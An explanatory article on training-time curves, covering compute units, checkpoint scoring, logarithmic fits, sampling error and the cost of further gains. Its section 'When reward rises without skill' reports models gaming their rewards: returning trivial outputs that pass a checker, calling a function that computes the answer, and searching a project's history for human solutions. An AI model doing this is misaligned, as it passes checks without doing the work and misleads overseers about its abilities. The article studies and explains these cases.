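# Training-time curves: measuring AI capability against GPU-hours and fitting logarithmic trends

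## What a training-time curve is and why it is drawn

A training-time curve plots an AI model's performance against the amount of training it has had so far. The horizontal axis usually measures compute, the amount of calculation used in training, though some researchers use training steps or hours instead. The vertical axis shows the model's score on a test. All the points come from one training run, so the curve shows how a single model improves, or occasionally gets worse, as training goes on.

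Two common units of compute are the GPU-hour and the FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so 80 processors running for 10 hours make 800 GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A new processor does more calculation in an hour than an old one, so the amount of calculation in a GPU-hour depends on the hardware, while a FLOP count does not.

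A language model is trained in several phases, and a training-time curve normally covers just one of them. In pretraining, usually the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, by comparing final answers with known ones and by running the code that the model wrote. Real pipelines have more phases. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists two further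 rounds of training on text after pretraining, then two rounds of fine-tuning, then RL with checked answers.

### From checkpoints to a curve

Drawing the curve requires testing the model before it is finished. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and anyone who has a checkpoint can test it like a finished model. Most companies don't release their intermediate checkpoints, but with *Olmo 3* (2025) the Allen Institute released checkpoints from every stage of development so that outsiders could study the training run as well as the finished model.

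The test problems should come from a held-out set, which contains the same kind of problems as the training set but is never used for training. Otherwise the curve might rise only because the model is memorising answers.

In RL studies the score is mostly the pass rate, also written pass@1, which is the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over a set of problems. A more lenient measure is pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem has a pass rate of 10% and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If a model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, it has the same pass rate, but its pass@8 is only 10%. Scores can change a lot within one run. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics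 competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during RL.

Compute grows by a large factor over a run, so researchers usually put it on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis equal distances mean equal additions. On a logarithmic one they mean equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 GPU-hours takes up as much room as the step from 200 to 400, or from 50,000 to 100,000. This keeps the early part of training from disappearing into the left edge. An ordinary axis can also hide small but real gains, as Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out. The price is that the eye loses track of cost. The whole second half of a run fits into a single doubling at the right-hand end, and a curve that climbs steadily across such a plot is one whose every further point costs more than the last. (A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so the model as it stood before training has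 no place on it.)

Such curves are much older than computers. Viering and Loog trace them to the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. In 1899 two Americans, Bryan and Harter, measured people learning telegraphic code and found what they called a plateau. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026), performance stalls there while the learner moves from letters to words, and later from words to phrases. Arguments about the right shape also began early. In 1919, according to *Seer* (2026), Thurstone tried 40 different curves on data from people learning to type and settled on a hyperbola. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Frank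 Rosenblatt applied the term "learning curve" to his perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958.

The term "learning curve" now has several meanings. Viering and Loog reserve it for performance against the number of training examples, and call the plot made during a single run a "training curve". Rosenblatt's learning curves were training curves by this definition. Novikov separates curves over sample size, curves over iterations of the training algorithm, and scaling laws, which relate error to model size, data and compute. He warns that calling a learning curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningful only if one specifies the horizontal axis.

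### Three plots that look alike

The same warning applies to charts of AI progress. A chart that shows a rising score, with a label such as "compute" or "date" on the horizontal axis, may be any of three different kinds of chart.

Each point on a training-time curve shows the same model after a different amount of training. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) stays fixed, and the training recipe usually does too.

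A plot of score against total compute across different models has one point for each finished model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply a formula for this kind of plot. The work comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, together with Google DeepMind. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability by fitting the models' results on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) jointly, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F, in FLOPs:

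C = k log(F) + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k sets how much capability increases when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The constant b is what Ho and colleagues call algorithmic quality: a model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, because models within a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so doubling compute adds 0.168 × log(2), or about 0.12 units of capability. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65, so closing that gap through compute alone would take roughly 28 times as much. This estimate is loose because k varies between families. Using the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20 lowers it to 16 times, while using the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12 raises it to a little over 100.

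k measures how scores change with compute across finished models of different sizes, not how fast a single model improves during training. The original LLaMA models range from 7 to 65 billion parameters, so moving right on this plot means a bigger model as well as more compute. The formula gives no reason to expect an early checkpoint of the largest model to score the same as a smaller model that finished training on the same compute.

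Prediction error can be misread in the same way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the error in predicting held-out data as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. Each value comes from a separate model, but the series looks like a record of one training run because pretraining works by reducing this error.

Plots of score against release date leave out compute and don't show how fast any one model improved during its own training. On Epoch AI's regularly updated, rescaled version of the capability scale, the best score so far has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) appeared. The figure for models without such reasoning is 6 points a year. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to four measures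 of this kind and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. The slope of such a plot combines the effects of everything that changed between releases, including training budgets, algorithms, the amount of RL and the compute that models use for each answer. Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much came from algorithms. On their original scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms with no extra compute would have produced about 0.3 of that (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5).

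### What a final score hides

Developers usually report one score per test for a finished model. A model that scores 60% may have been stuck there since the middle of the run, or it may still have been gaining four points with every doubling of compute when training ended. More training would be useless in the first case but could well be worthwhile in the second. Reporting the starting score as well does not help much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% and final score of 71.0% would fit either a run that was still improving at the end or one that had levelled off long before.

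Comparisons between training recipes suffer more. Take two invented runs, each starting from the same model but using a different recipe:

| GPU-hours | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 40% | 43% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Run B | 28% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 52% | 58% | 64% |

A team that tries both recipes for 800 GPU-hours and compares only the final scores will choose A, which is three points ahead. But the curves show B gaining six points per doubling of GPU-hours and A only three. If these trends continue, B catches up at 1,600 GPU-hours and leads by six points at 6,400. The example assumes that they do, but a real run B might level off at 50% and never catch up, and its first 800 GPU-hours might show no sign of this.

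Curves do cross in practice. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with the more complex decision tree on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with the trees ahead once there was enough data. Those curves have training examples on the horizontal axis, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with compute, where RL methods that look better on a small budget can turn out worse on a large one.

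A final score also doesn't show when a model acquired a skill, which a developer needs to know to test for dangerous capabilities during training. Timing matters for basic research as well. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares how well a language model's internal states predict activity in the left and right sides of the human brain. A difference between the two sides emerges along with the model's formal linguistic competence, roughly its command of the rules of a language. Testing only the finished model would show both, but not that they emerged together. The study used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2, an earlier Allen Institute model, spaced about evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens of training text, so each checkpoint had seen about two and a half times as much text as the one before. With even spacing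 on an ordinary scale, the second checkpoint would have come at around 445 billion tokens, too late to catch early changes.

Then there is the question of whether the run needed to go on so long. Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, turned the training-time curve into a rule for stopping. Their method tests checkpoints as training proceeds and fits this curve to the scores so far:

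score = a(1 − e^(−bF)) + c

F is the compute spent, c the score at the start, a the total gain still possible from there, and b the rate at which the curve levels off. (These letters are unrelated to those in the capability formula above.) The fit leaves out any checkpoint that scores below the best earlier one. The method uses the fitted curve to forecast the score at the end of the full budget. It then checks whether the current checkpoint, with several attempts at each problem, already matches that forecast, and whether stopping now would use less compute overall. Training stops once both conditions hold and ten further checks bring no improvement.

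Amer and colleagues tried the rule on published checkpoints of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the rule saved 90.7% of the training FLOPs, and the chosen checkpoint scored about 0.6 points higher than the finished model, a difference of one problem. The best possible choice of checkpoint would have saved 92.4%, or 85.5% after counting the compute used for the repeated attempts during training.

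These savings are large, but the comparison behind them favors the early checkpoint. It had eight attempts at each problem and got credit if any of them worked, while the finished model had one. Amer and colleagues report that the finished model wins when both have the same number of attempts. They also tried ordinary early stopping, which halts a run once the score has failed to improve for a set number of checks, and gave both models a single attempt. With a limit of ten checks, it saved 93% of the compute and lost 3 points. With a limit of twenty, it saved 70% and lost 1.2 points, and with fifty it never stopped the run.

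So the curve showed that extra attempts could stand in for nine-tenths of TinyLlama's training, at least for a user who has some way of picking the right answer out of eight, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. It did not show that this training was useless, and the extra attempts cost money every time someone uses the model. Amer and colleagues estimate that if stopping a run of 3 trillion tokens early cuts training compute to 40%, and each answer takes eight times as much compute, the saving is gone after about 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens each.

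## How compute and capability are measured at each checkpoint

Each point on a training-time curve pairs the compute used so far with the checkpoint's score. Neither measurement has a standard definition, and changing either definition can alter the curve's shape as well as its scale.

### Units of compute

Besides GPU-hours and FLOPs, researchers use elapsed time, tokens and optimizer steps for the horizontal axis. An optimizer step is one update of the model's parameters. In RL, a step usually means generating a batch of answers, scoring them and adjusting the model.

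*Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, used 32 GPUs for about 48 hours of RL, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Converting GPU-hours to FLOPs requires the chip's peak speed and its utilization, the share of that peak it reaches. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second at 40% utilization does 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour. As a rule of thumb for estimating FLOPs from token counts, training takes about 6 FLOPs per token for each parameter the model uses on that token.

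*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's report on its reasoning model of the same name, gives enough figures to convert one training run's compute into GPU-hours. The base model uses about 35 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Its GB200 processors have a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second and ran at about 20% utilization, so each performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs an hour. The run should have needed about 3.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly 430 hours (18 days) on 8,192 processors.

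Microsoft AI's figures provide a check on this estimate. The company reports 51 hours of overhead and says that an ideal run would have taken 90% of the actual time, which implies a run of 510 hours, 459 of them productive. The estimate is about 7% too low, which is good for a rule that ignores some of the arithmetic relating tokens to one another.

Two teams could report different utilization percentages for the same run, depending on how they calculate them. Microsoft AI divides by the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, although some of the work runs in a faster 8-bit format, and it doesn't count arithmetic that the system repeats to save memory.

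### What a GPU-hour includes

GPU-hours, unlike a count of useful FLOPs, include time when the processor does nothing useful. The 51 hours of overhead in Microsoft's run used about 418,000 GPU-hours. Slowdowns took 18 of the 51 hours, and the job was not training at all for another 14. Repeating work after falling back to an earlier checkpoint took 6.5 hours.

The amount of computation newer hardware does in a GPU-hour depends on how well engineers use it. A GB200 is nominally two and a half times as fast as the 10¹⁵-FLOP chip above, but if it runs at 20% utilization and the other chip at 40%, it does only 1.25 times as much in an hour. An earlier version of Microsoft's model started at 18% utilization, and software improvements raised this to 22%. That cuts the GPU-hours for the same training by 18%, so a curve plotted against GPU-hours would show faster learning even though only the software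 had improved. Khatri and colleagues saw a similar effect in RL with a way of scheduling the work that left processors idle less often. The score rose faster per GPU-hour but approached about the same final level.

Reported GPU time also depends on what is counted. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports both the measured duration of the training steps and the time the GPUs were reserved. In its mathematics run, the measured time was 715 GPU-seconds per step and the reserved time was 809, or 13% more. In a run on logic puzzles, the gap was under 2%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for each stage of training but leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries. For one stage it lists reserved time, including startup and recovery from failures, so a total across stages might mix different measures.

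### Why a step of RL has no fixed cost

In pretraining, a step normally processes a fixed number of tokens, so steps, tokens and FLOPs rise together. RL steps vary far more:

| RL run | Steps | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | about 101,000 | 9.7 |
| *Glasseek* | 100 | 1,536 | 15.4 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 40 | 763 | 19.1 |
| *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning*, mathematics run | 80 | 18 | 0.22 |

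The first row comes from DeepSeek (2025), which used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 512 answers, and each answer took about 70 GPU-seconds. In *Glasseek*, a step covered 128 answers, and each took about seven GPU-minutes.

The compute per step also changes within a run, because models trained by RL on reasoning tasks tend to write longer answers as training proceeds. R1-Zero's answers lengthened throughout training. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and score both jumped. A reader who didn't know about the new limit might think the model had suddenly learned something new. Microsoft AI began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and doubled it repeatedly to 128,000, to avoid using compute on long answers before the model could benefit from them.

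Longer answers matter so much because generating answers takes up most of the hardware. In Microsoft's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated answers and only 768 updated the model. Some of those answers are never used in training, because the system first tries each problem 16 times and drops it if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the tries succeed. Counting only the tokens used in updates would leave out the compute used to generate the discarded answers.

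When later training steps take more GPU-hours than earlier ones, a score that rises in a straight line against the logarithm of steps can curve when plotted against the logarithm of GPU-hours. For example, if each of the first 1,000 steps takes 1 GPU-hour and each of the next 1,000 takes 3, the second thousand steps double the step count but quadruple the total GPU-hours, from 1,000 to 4,000. If the score rises by six points over those steps, it gains six points per doubling of steps but only three per doubling of GPU-hours.

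### Reading a curve sideways

When one recipe scores two points more than another, the size of the improvement is hard to judge. One solution is to use the baseline recipe's curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same score.

Microsoft AI uses this method to choose between model designs. It fits a curve f to the baseline's loss (its error in predicting text) at different training costs. If a new design reaches loss L′ at cost C′, its efficiency gain is

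EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

Here f⁻¹(L′) is the compute the baseline would need to reach L′. A ratio of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute than the new design, so anything above 1 favours the new design. Compute can be measured in FLOPs or training time, and in one comparison the choice of measure determined the result.

The comparison concerned mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Microsoft's baseline alternates these layers with ordinary ones. The two alternatives use experts in every layer:

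| Design | Efficiency gain in FLOPs | Efficiency gain in time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, one of them always active | 1.03 | 0.82 |

Microsoft kept the baseline, which would need 3% more FLOPs but 18% less time to match the design in the bottom row. It would need less time because the new design takes about 26% longer to do the same amount of arithmetic (1.03 / 0.82 ≈ 1.26).

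Microsoft AI normally measures compute in FLOPs rather than training time. Engineers have often spent years speeding up established designs, so a comparison by time would put new designs at a disadvantage. FLOPs are better for judging which design would win with equal engineering effort, while time is more useful to a team that has to train a model next month with the software it has.

Microsoft's baseline curve runs through finished models of several sizes. The same trick works on a true training-time curve, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, show. They built language models with removable modules, so that a developer could switch off, say, a model's knowledge of virology, and they needed a measure of how much of a skill remained. They tested an ordinary model about 100 times during training, at equal intervals, and fitted its loss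 L after s steps with

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

A, s₀ and α are constants that the fit chooses. Solving for s gives the step-equivalent of any loss, the number of steps at which the ordinary model reaches it:

s = (A/L)^(1/α) − s₀

Roland and colleagues divide this by the step-equivalent of the ordinary model's final loss to get what they call the compute ratio. They can use steps in place of FLOPs because the ordinary model has a fixed size. That would be wrong for an RL run in which answers get longer during training.

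One test used children's stories sorted by theme. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. A modular model with its deadline module switched off scored 0.61. Such gaps would look small in raw loss. If α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's final value gives a compute ratio of (1/1.05)¹⁰, or 0.61.

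This sensitivity also magnifies errors. On a curve that gains three points per doubling of compute, misjudging the score by one point changes the compute estimate by 26%. Where the curve has flattened to half a point per doubling, the same mistake changes it by a factor of four. A score better than the baseline's last one has no match on the measured curve, so its compute estimate relies on the fitted formula alone. In one test by Roland and colleagues, for example, a modular model had a compute ratio of 1.11 on the skills it was supposed to keep, which corresponds to a point 11% past the end of the baseline's training.

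### Where the axis starts

An RL run begins with a pretrained model, so its compute can be counted from zero or from the pretraining total. This choice makes a very large difference on a logarithmic axis.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. On a logarithmic axis of total compute, the whole run goes from 1 to 1.0375 times the pretraining figure, which is less than a fiftieth of the distance between one power of ten and the next. If the axis counts only RL compute, the part of the run from 100 to 100,000 GPU-hours covers three powers of ten.

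Slopes change just as much. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's pass rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL (71.0% in the first version of the paper). On the total-compute axis, that is a gain of 62 points in about a twentieth of a doubling, or more than 1,000 points per doubling, although the maximum score is 100.

The choice between RL compute and total compute also changes the shape of the curve. A logarithmic axis is almost linear over such a short range, so a score that rises in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute will rise steeply and then flatten against the logarithm of total compute. Slopes from the two plots cannot be compared. Total compute is the right measure of the resources used to make a model, while RL compute is the right measure for estimating the gain from the next doubling of RL.

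Restarts also complicate the compute count. When an RL run became unstable, Microsoft AI sometimes trained a fresh copy of the starting model on about a million answers generated during that run, then resumed RL from there. The new model gains most of the old one's skill without repeating its training. Counting only the new model's compute therefore understates what it took to reach that skill, while adding all of the earlier run's compute includes whatever that run wasted before it failed.

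### What goes on the vertical axis

Of the scores used in RL, the training reward takes the least extra compute to measure, because it is the average mark for answers that the model writes during training anyway. It is also the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a correct answer and to the required format, so the reward could rise because R1-Zero had learned to put its answer between the right markers. Microsoft's reward penalizes length during most of training. Its system also trains only on problems that the model currently solves between 10% and 80% of the time. As the model improves, easy problems drop out and hard ones come in, so the average reward could stay level while the model gets much better.

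A held-out pass rate avoids this because the problems stay the same. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model try each one 16 times after every 100 steps. These problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a rising score showed improvement on that kind of problem but perhaps not on others. They also tested checkpoints on the 2024 AIME to see whether the skill carried over, and those scores rose too.

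Public benchmarks allow comparison with other models, but copies of them leak into training data. Microsoft AI found that GitHub, a code-sharing site, holds many copies of nearly every public benchmark, usually with solutions. In its experiments, adding data meant to improve programming sometimes raised scores on tests of obscure general knowledge, because the data contained test questions.

Microsoft AI prefers to track pretraining by measuring loss on private text. This takes little compute because the model only has to predict existing text, and formatting affects loss less than it affects other measures. A multiple-choice test also measures whether the model understands the multiple-choice format, an ability that pretraining tends to produce only at a surprisingly large scale, so a model could know the facts for some time before its score improved. However, loss measures how well a model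 predicts a good solution that somebody else wrote. It doesn't show whether the model could have written one, which is what RL is supposed to teach. A single loss figure may also reflect a choice about which skills matter most. Microsoft combines nearly 40 tests into one number, and programming makes up half of it.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use wins and losses against opponents. If one player is d points above another, its expected share of the wins is

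1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Microsoft AI's tests with human judges, MAI-Thinking-1 won 49% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tied 6%. Counting a tie as half a win gives a score of 52%, which corresponds to a lead of about 14 Elo points. Unlike a pass rate, an Elo rating has no upper limit. Gaining 100 points raises a model's expected score from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, but only from 90% to 94% against a much weaker one. A model whose Elo rating rose steadily would therefore appear to slow down on a test it had nearly mastered. But Elo ratings are relative to the opponents, so a training-time curve in Elo needs the same opponents for every checkpoint.

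### Sampling error at a checkpoint

The AIME has 30 problems a year. Suppose a checkpoint tries each of them 32 times and gets half of the 960 answers right. If the answers were independent and to unrelated questions, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) would be 1.6 percentage points. For most purposes this estimate is far too low, because there are only 30 problems.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of error. A model gives different answers when it tries the same question again, and a different set of equally good questions would have produced a different score. The variances (squared standard errors) of the two add up. With n problems and k attempts at each,

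variance of the score = V/n + W/(nk)

The model solves each problem with some probability p. V is the variance of p across problems, and W is the average of p(1 − p). More attempts per problem shrink only the term containing W.

To put numbers on this, assume that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, and the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Test | From attempts | From choice of problems | Total |
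|---|---|---|---|
| 30 problems, 1 attempt each | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 30 problems, 32 attempts each | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 problems, 16 attempts each | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Increasing attempts per problem from one to 32 removes most of the error from attempts. Even a million attempts would leave the total error at 5.3 points. The bottom row matches the size of the held-out test that Khatri and colleagues used.

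Two checkpoints from the same run are tested on the same 30 problems, so the choice of problems doesn't affect whether the score on those problems rose. The only relevant error comes from variation between attempts, which gives the difference between two checkpoints a standard error of about 1.9 points. A gain of less than about four points could therefore be chance. On a curve that rises three points per doubling of compute, two checkpoints one doubling apart could appear in the wrong order.

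It is harder to say whether the model has become better at contest mathematics in general. A five-point gain could come from just three problems on which the model's chance of success rose from 50% to 100%, with no change on the other 27. Another contest might contain no such problems, or six. In this example, the choice of problems alone gives the gain a standard error of 2.7 points, however many attempts the model makes.

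Some published curves are smoother than these figures suggest because they show averages. Microsoft AI plots the mean of three neighbouring checkpoints for its mathematics and programming scores. This reduces the error from variation between attempts by about 40%, but not the error from the choice of problems. It also spreads any sudden jump over three checkpoints. The formula also leaves out differences between training runs. A second run with a different seed would give a somewhat different curve, and researchers would have to repeat the run to measure the difference.

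### When reward rises without skill

Even a large test with many attempts can overstate capability if it uses the training problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a checker can prove that a program meets a written specification. The reward was 1 for a program that passed the checker, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed the proof, and 0 otherwise. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, although the reward on the training problems had reached 0.752, a typical sign of overfitting.

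Tan read some of the programs behind the held-out curve's apparent success and found that many were trivial. One task's specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero and the checker correctly accepted it. Another specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Using held-out problems did not prevent this because their specifications had the same faults as those in the training set.

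The system's cheating check denied reward to programs that altered the specification or switched off the proof, but it missed programs that returned zero, because they did neither. Microsoft AI had similar trouble with programming tasks taken from real software projects. The model sometimes searched a project's stored history for the human solution. An AI monitor and human reviewers found this by reading what the model had done, and the team then removed the later history.

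Tan next used another AI model to select tasks with sound specifications and trained again. This time the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure the amount of cheating in the first run, because the new tasks were also harder, came from more sources and required a different output format. Tan's evidence of cheating comes from only five held-out problems, which the system had logged at each test, so the share of the original gain that was genuine remains unknown.

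Partial credit also makes low scores hard to interpret. Tan's summary treats the final score of 0.097 as a pass rate of 9.7%, but a model would score 0.1 if all its programs compiled and none passed the checker. Partial credit matters less at high scores, where a reward of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of programs passed.

In a last experiment, which reported the results separately, Tan gave a larger model up to four tries at each problem and showed it the checker's error messages after each failure. During training, the share of tries on held-out problems that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share that passed the checker rose from 1–2% to about 10%. The share of problems solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The last two measures agree, since the model used an average of 3.14 tries per problem by the end, and 31.1 divided by 3.14 is 9.9. A plot of this run could therefore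 end at 67%, 31% or 10%, depending on the measure used.

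## The logarithmic fit and what its slope means

The simplest formula for a training-time curve is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis:

R(C) = a + b ln C

R is the score in percentage points, C is the compute used so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. Ho and colleagues' formula for finished models has the same form, but C stood for capability there. The slope b sets how fast the score rises. Because ln 1 is zero, the constant a is the fitted score at one unit of compute, so switching from GPU-hours to GPU-days changes a but not b.

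AI researchers usually call this relationship "log-linear". Strictly, that name is for charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, and this relationship is "linear-log". Toby Ord proposes the name "log-x chart" in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), because the older names are only useful to people who remember which axis comes first.

### Fitting the line

Researchers normally find a and b by least squares. They take the logarithm of compute at each checkpoint, xᵢ = ln Cᵢ, and look for the line with the smallest total of squared gaps between line and measured scores:

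Σ (Rᵢ − a − b xᵢ)²

The best values have exact formulas, in which x̄ and R̄ are averages over all the checkpoints:

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

a = R̄ − b x̄

With only two checkpoints, the fitted line passes through both. Suppose a hypothetical run scores 20% after 100 GPU-hours and 30% after 1,000. The logarithm rises by ln 10, or 2.303, while the score rises by 10 points, so b is 10/2.303, or 4.34. Then a is 20 − 4.34 × ln 100, which is zero. The line predicts 40% at 10,000 GPU-hours, since each tenfold increase adds ten points.

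The reliability of the slope b depends heavily on the range of compute that the checkpoints cover. Suppose a team has seven checkpoints, each with twice the compute of the one before, and each score has a random error of 1.3 points from making 32 attempts at each of 30 problems. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.25 points per doubling. If all seven checkpoints came from the last doubling of the run, it would be about 1.5 points per doubling, far too large for measuring a slope of three points per doubling. Testing at regular intervals concentrates the scores in that last doubling. A team that tests every 100 steps of a 6,400-step run collects half of its 64 scores after step 3,200.

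### What each further point costs

Doubling the compute adds the same number of points at any stage of the run:

R(2C) − R(C) = b ln(2C) − b ln C = b ln 2

In the invented run, each doubling of compute adds 4.34 × 0.693, or about three points. But each doubling takes twice as much compute as the one before, so the gain from a single GPU-hour keeps shrinking. The derivative of the formula is b/C, so one more GPU-hour adds about 0.043 points at 100 GPU-hours and 0.00043 points at 10,000.

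Solving for C gives the compute needed for any score:

C = e^((R − a)/b)

Each further point multiplies the total compute by e^(1/b), which is 1.26 here, so the cost of a point grows exponentially. The table prices each ten-point gain at $2 per GPU-hour, a typical cloud price according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*:

| Gain | Extra GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 900 | $1,800 |
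| 30% to 40% | 9,000 | $18,000 |
| 40% to 50% | 90,000 | $180,000 |
| 50% to 60% | 900,000 | $1.8 million |

The last gain takes nine times as much compute as the whole run up to that point. It could still be worthwhile, because the formula gives only the compute needed to gain ten points, not how useful they are. A programming model that succeeds 60% of the time might be far more useful than one that succeeds 50% of the time.

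Improvements to a training recipe can change a, b or both. A recipe that needs half the compute for every score changes the formula to a + b ln(2C), which raises the whole line by b ln 2, or three points, without changing its slope. A recipe that doubles b matters much more at scale, because going from 20% to 60% then takes 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times. Ord gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The compute needed still rises exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, but the exponent halves, which doubles the slope on a log-x chart.

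A straight line on its own is weak evidence of a clever method. Ord points to experiments in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those results also looked roughly straight between about 20% and 80% on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, made log-x charts of RL famous. Its chart has two panels, both plotting pass@1 on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The left panel shows compute used for RL, and the right shows test-time compute, also called inference compute, which the model uses while working on an answer. The points in both panels rise in a roughly straight line. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, read the right panel at the time as a linear gain in accuracy for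 an exponential increase in compute.

The AIME is a public contest, so the scores measure held-out performance as long as none of its problems leaked into the training data. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so a reader could see that o1 improved steadily but not whether the run used a thousand GPU-hours or a million. A later version of the chart has relative numbers, as Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), and they show that each panel covers a factor of about 100 in compute.

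OpenAI showed a longer curve in April 2025, in its launch video for o3, the successor to o1. The curve covers a 1,000-fold increase in training compute for o1 and a further 10-fold increase for o3, with AIME scores rising from about 26% to 88%. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis included. Epoch AI thinks the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest point has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training, including pretraining, would do very badly on the AIME.

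### Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1

Two companies made similar claims in 2026, with more detail about the tests but not much more about compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) has one plot for training problems and another for held-out ones, both with compute measured in RL steps. Meta reports log-linear growth only on the training problems, in both pass@1 and pass@16 (where one success in 16 attempts is enough). For the held-out problems, it says only that the model "smoothly improves".

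Meta takes the rise in both measures as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. That is reasonable, because RL could raise pass@1 just by making the model more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally, but then pass@16 would hardly move. The two lines also can't both stay straight for long. If every problem were equally hard, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% would raise pass@16 from 81% to 97%, and a further rise to 30% would add less than three points.

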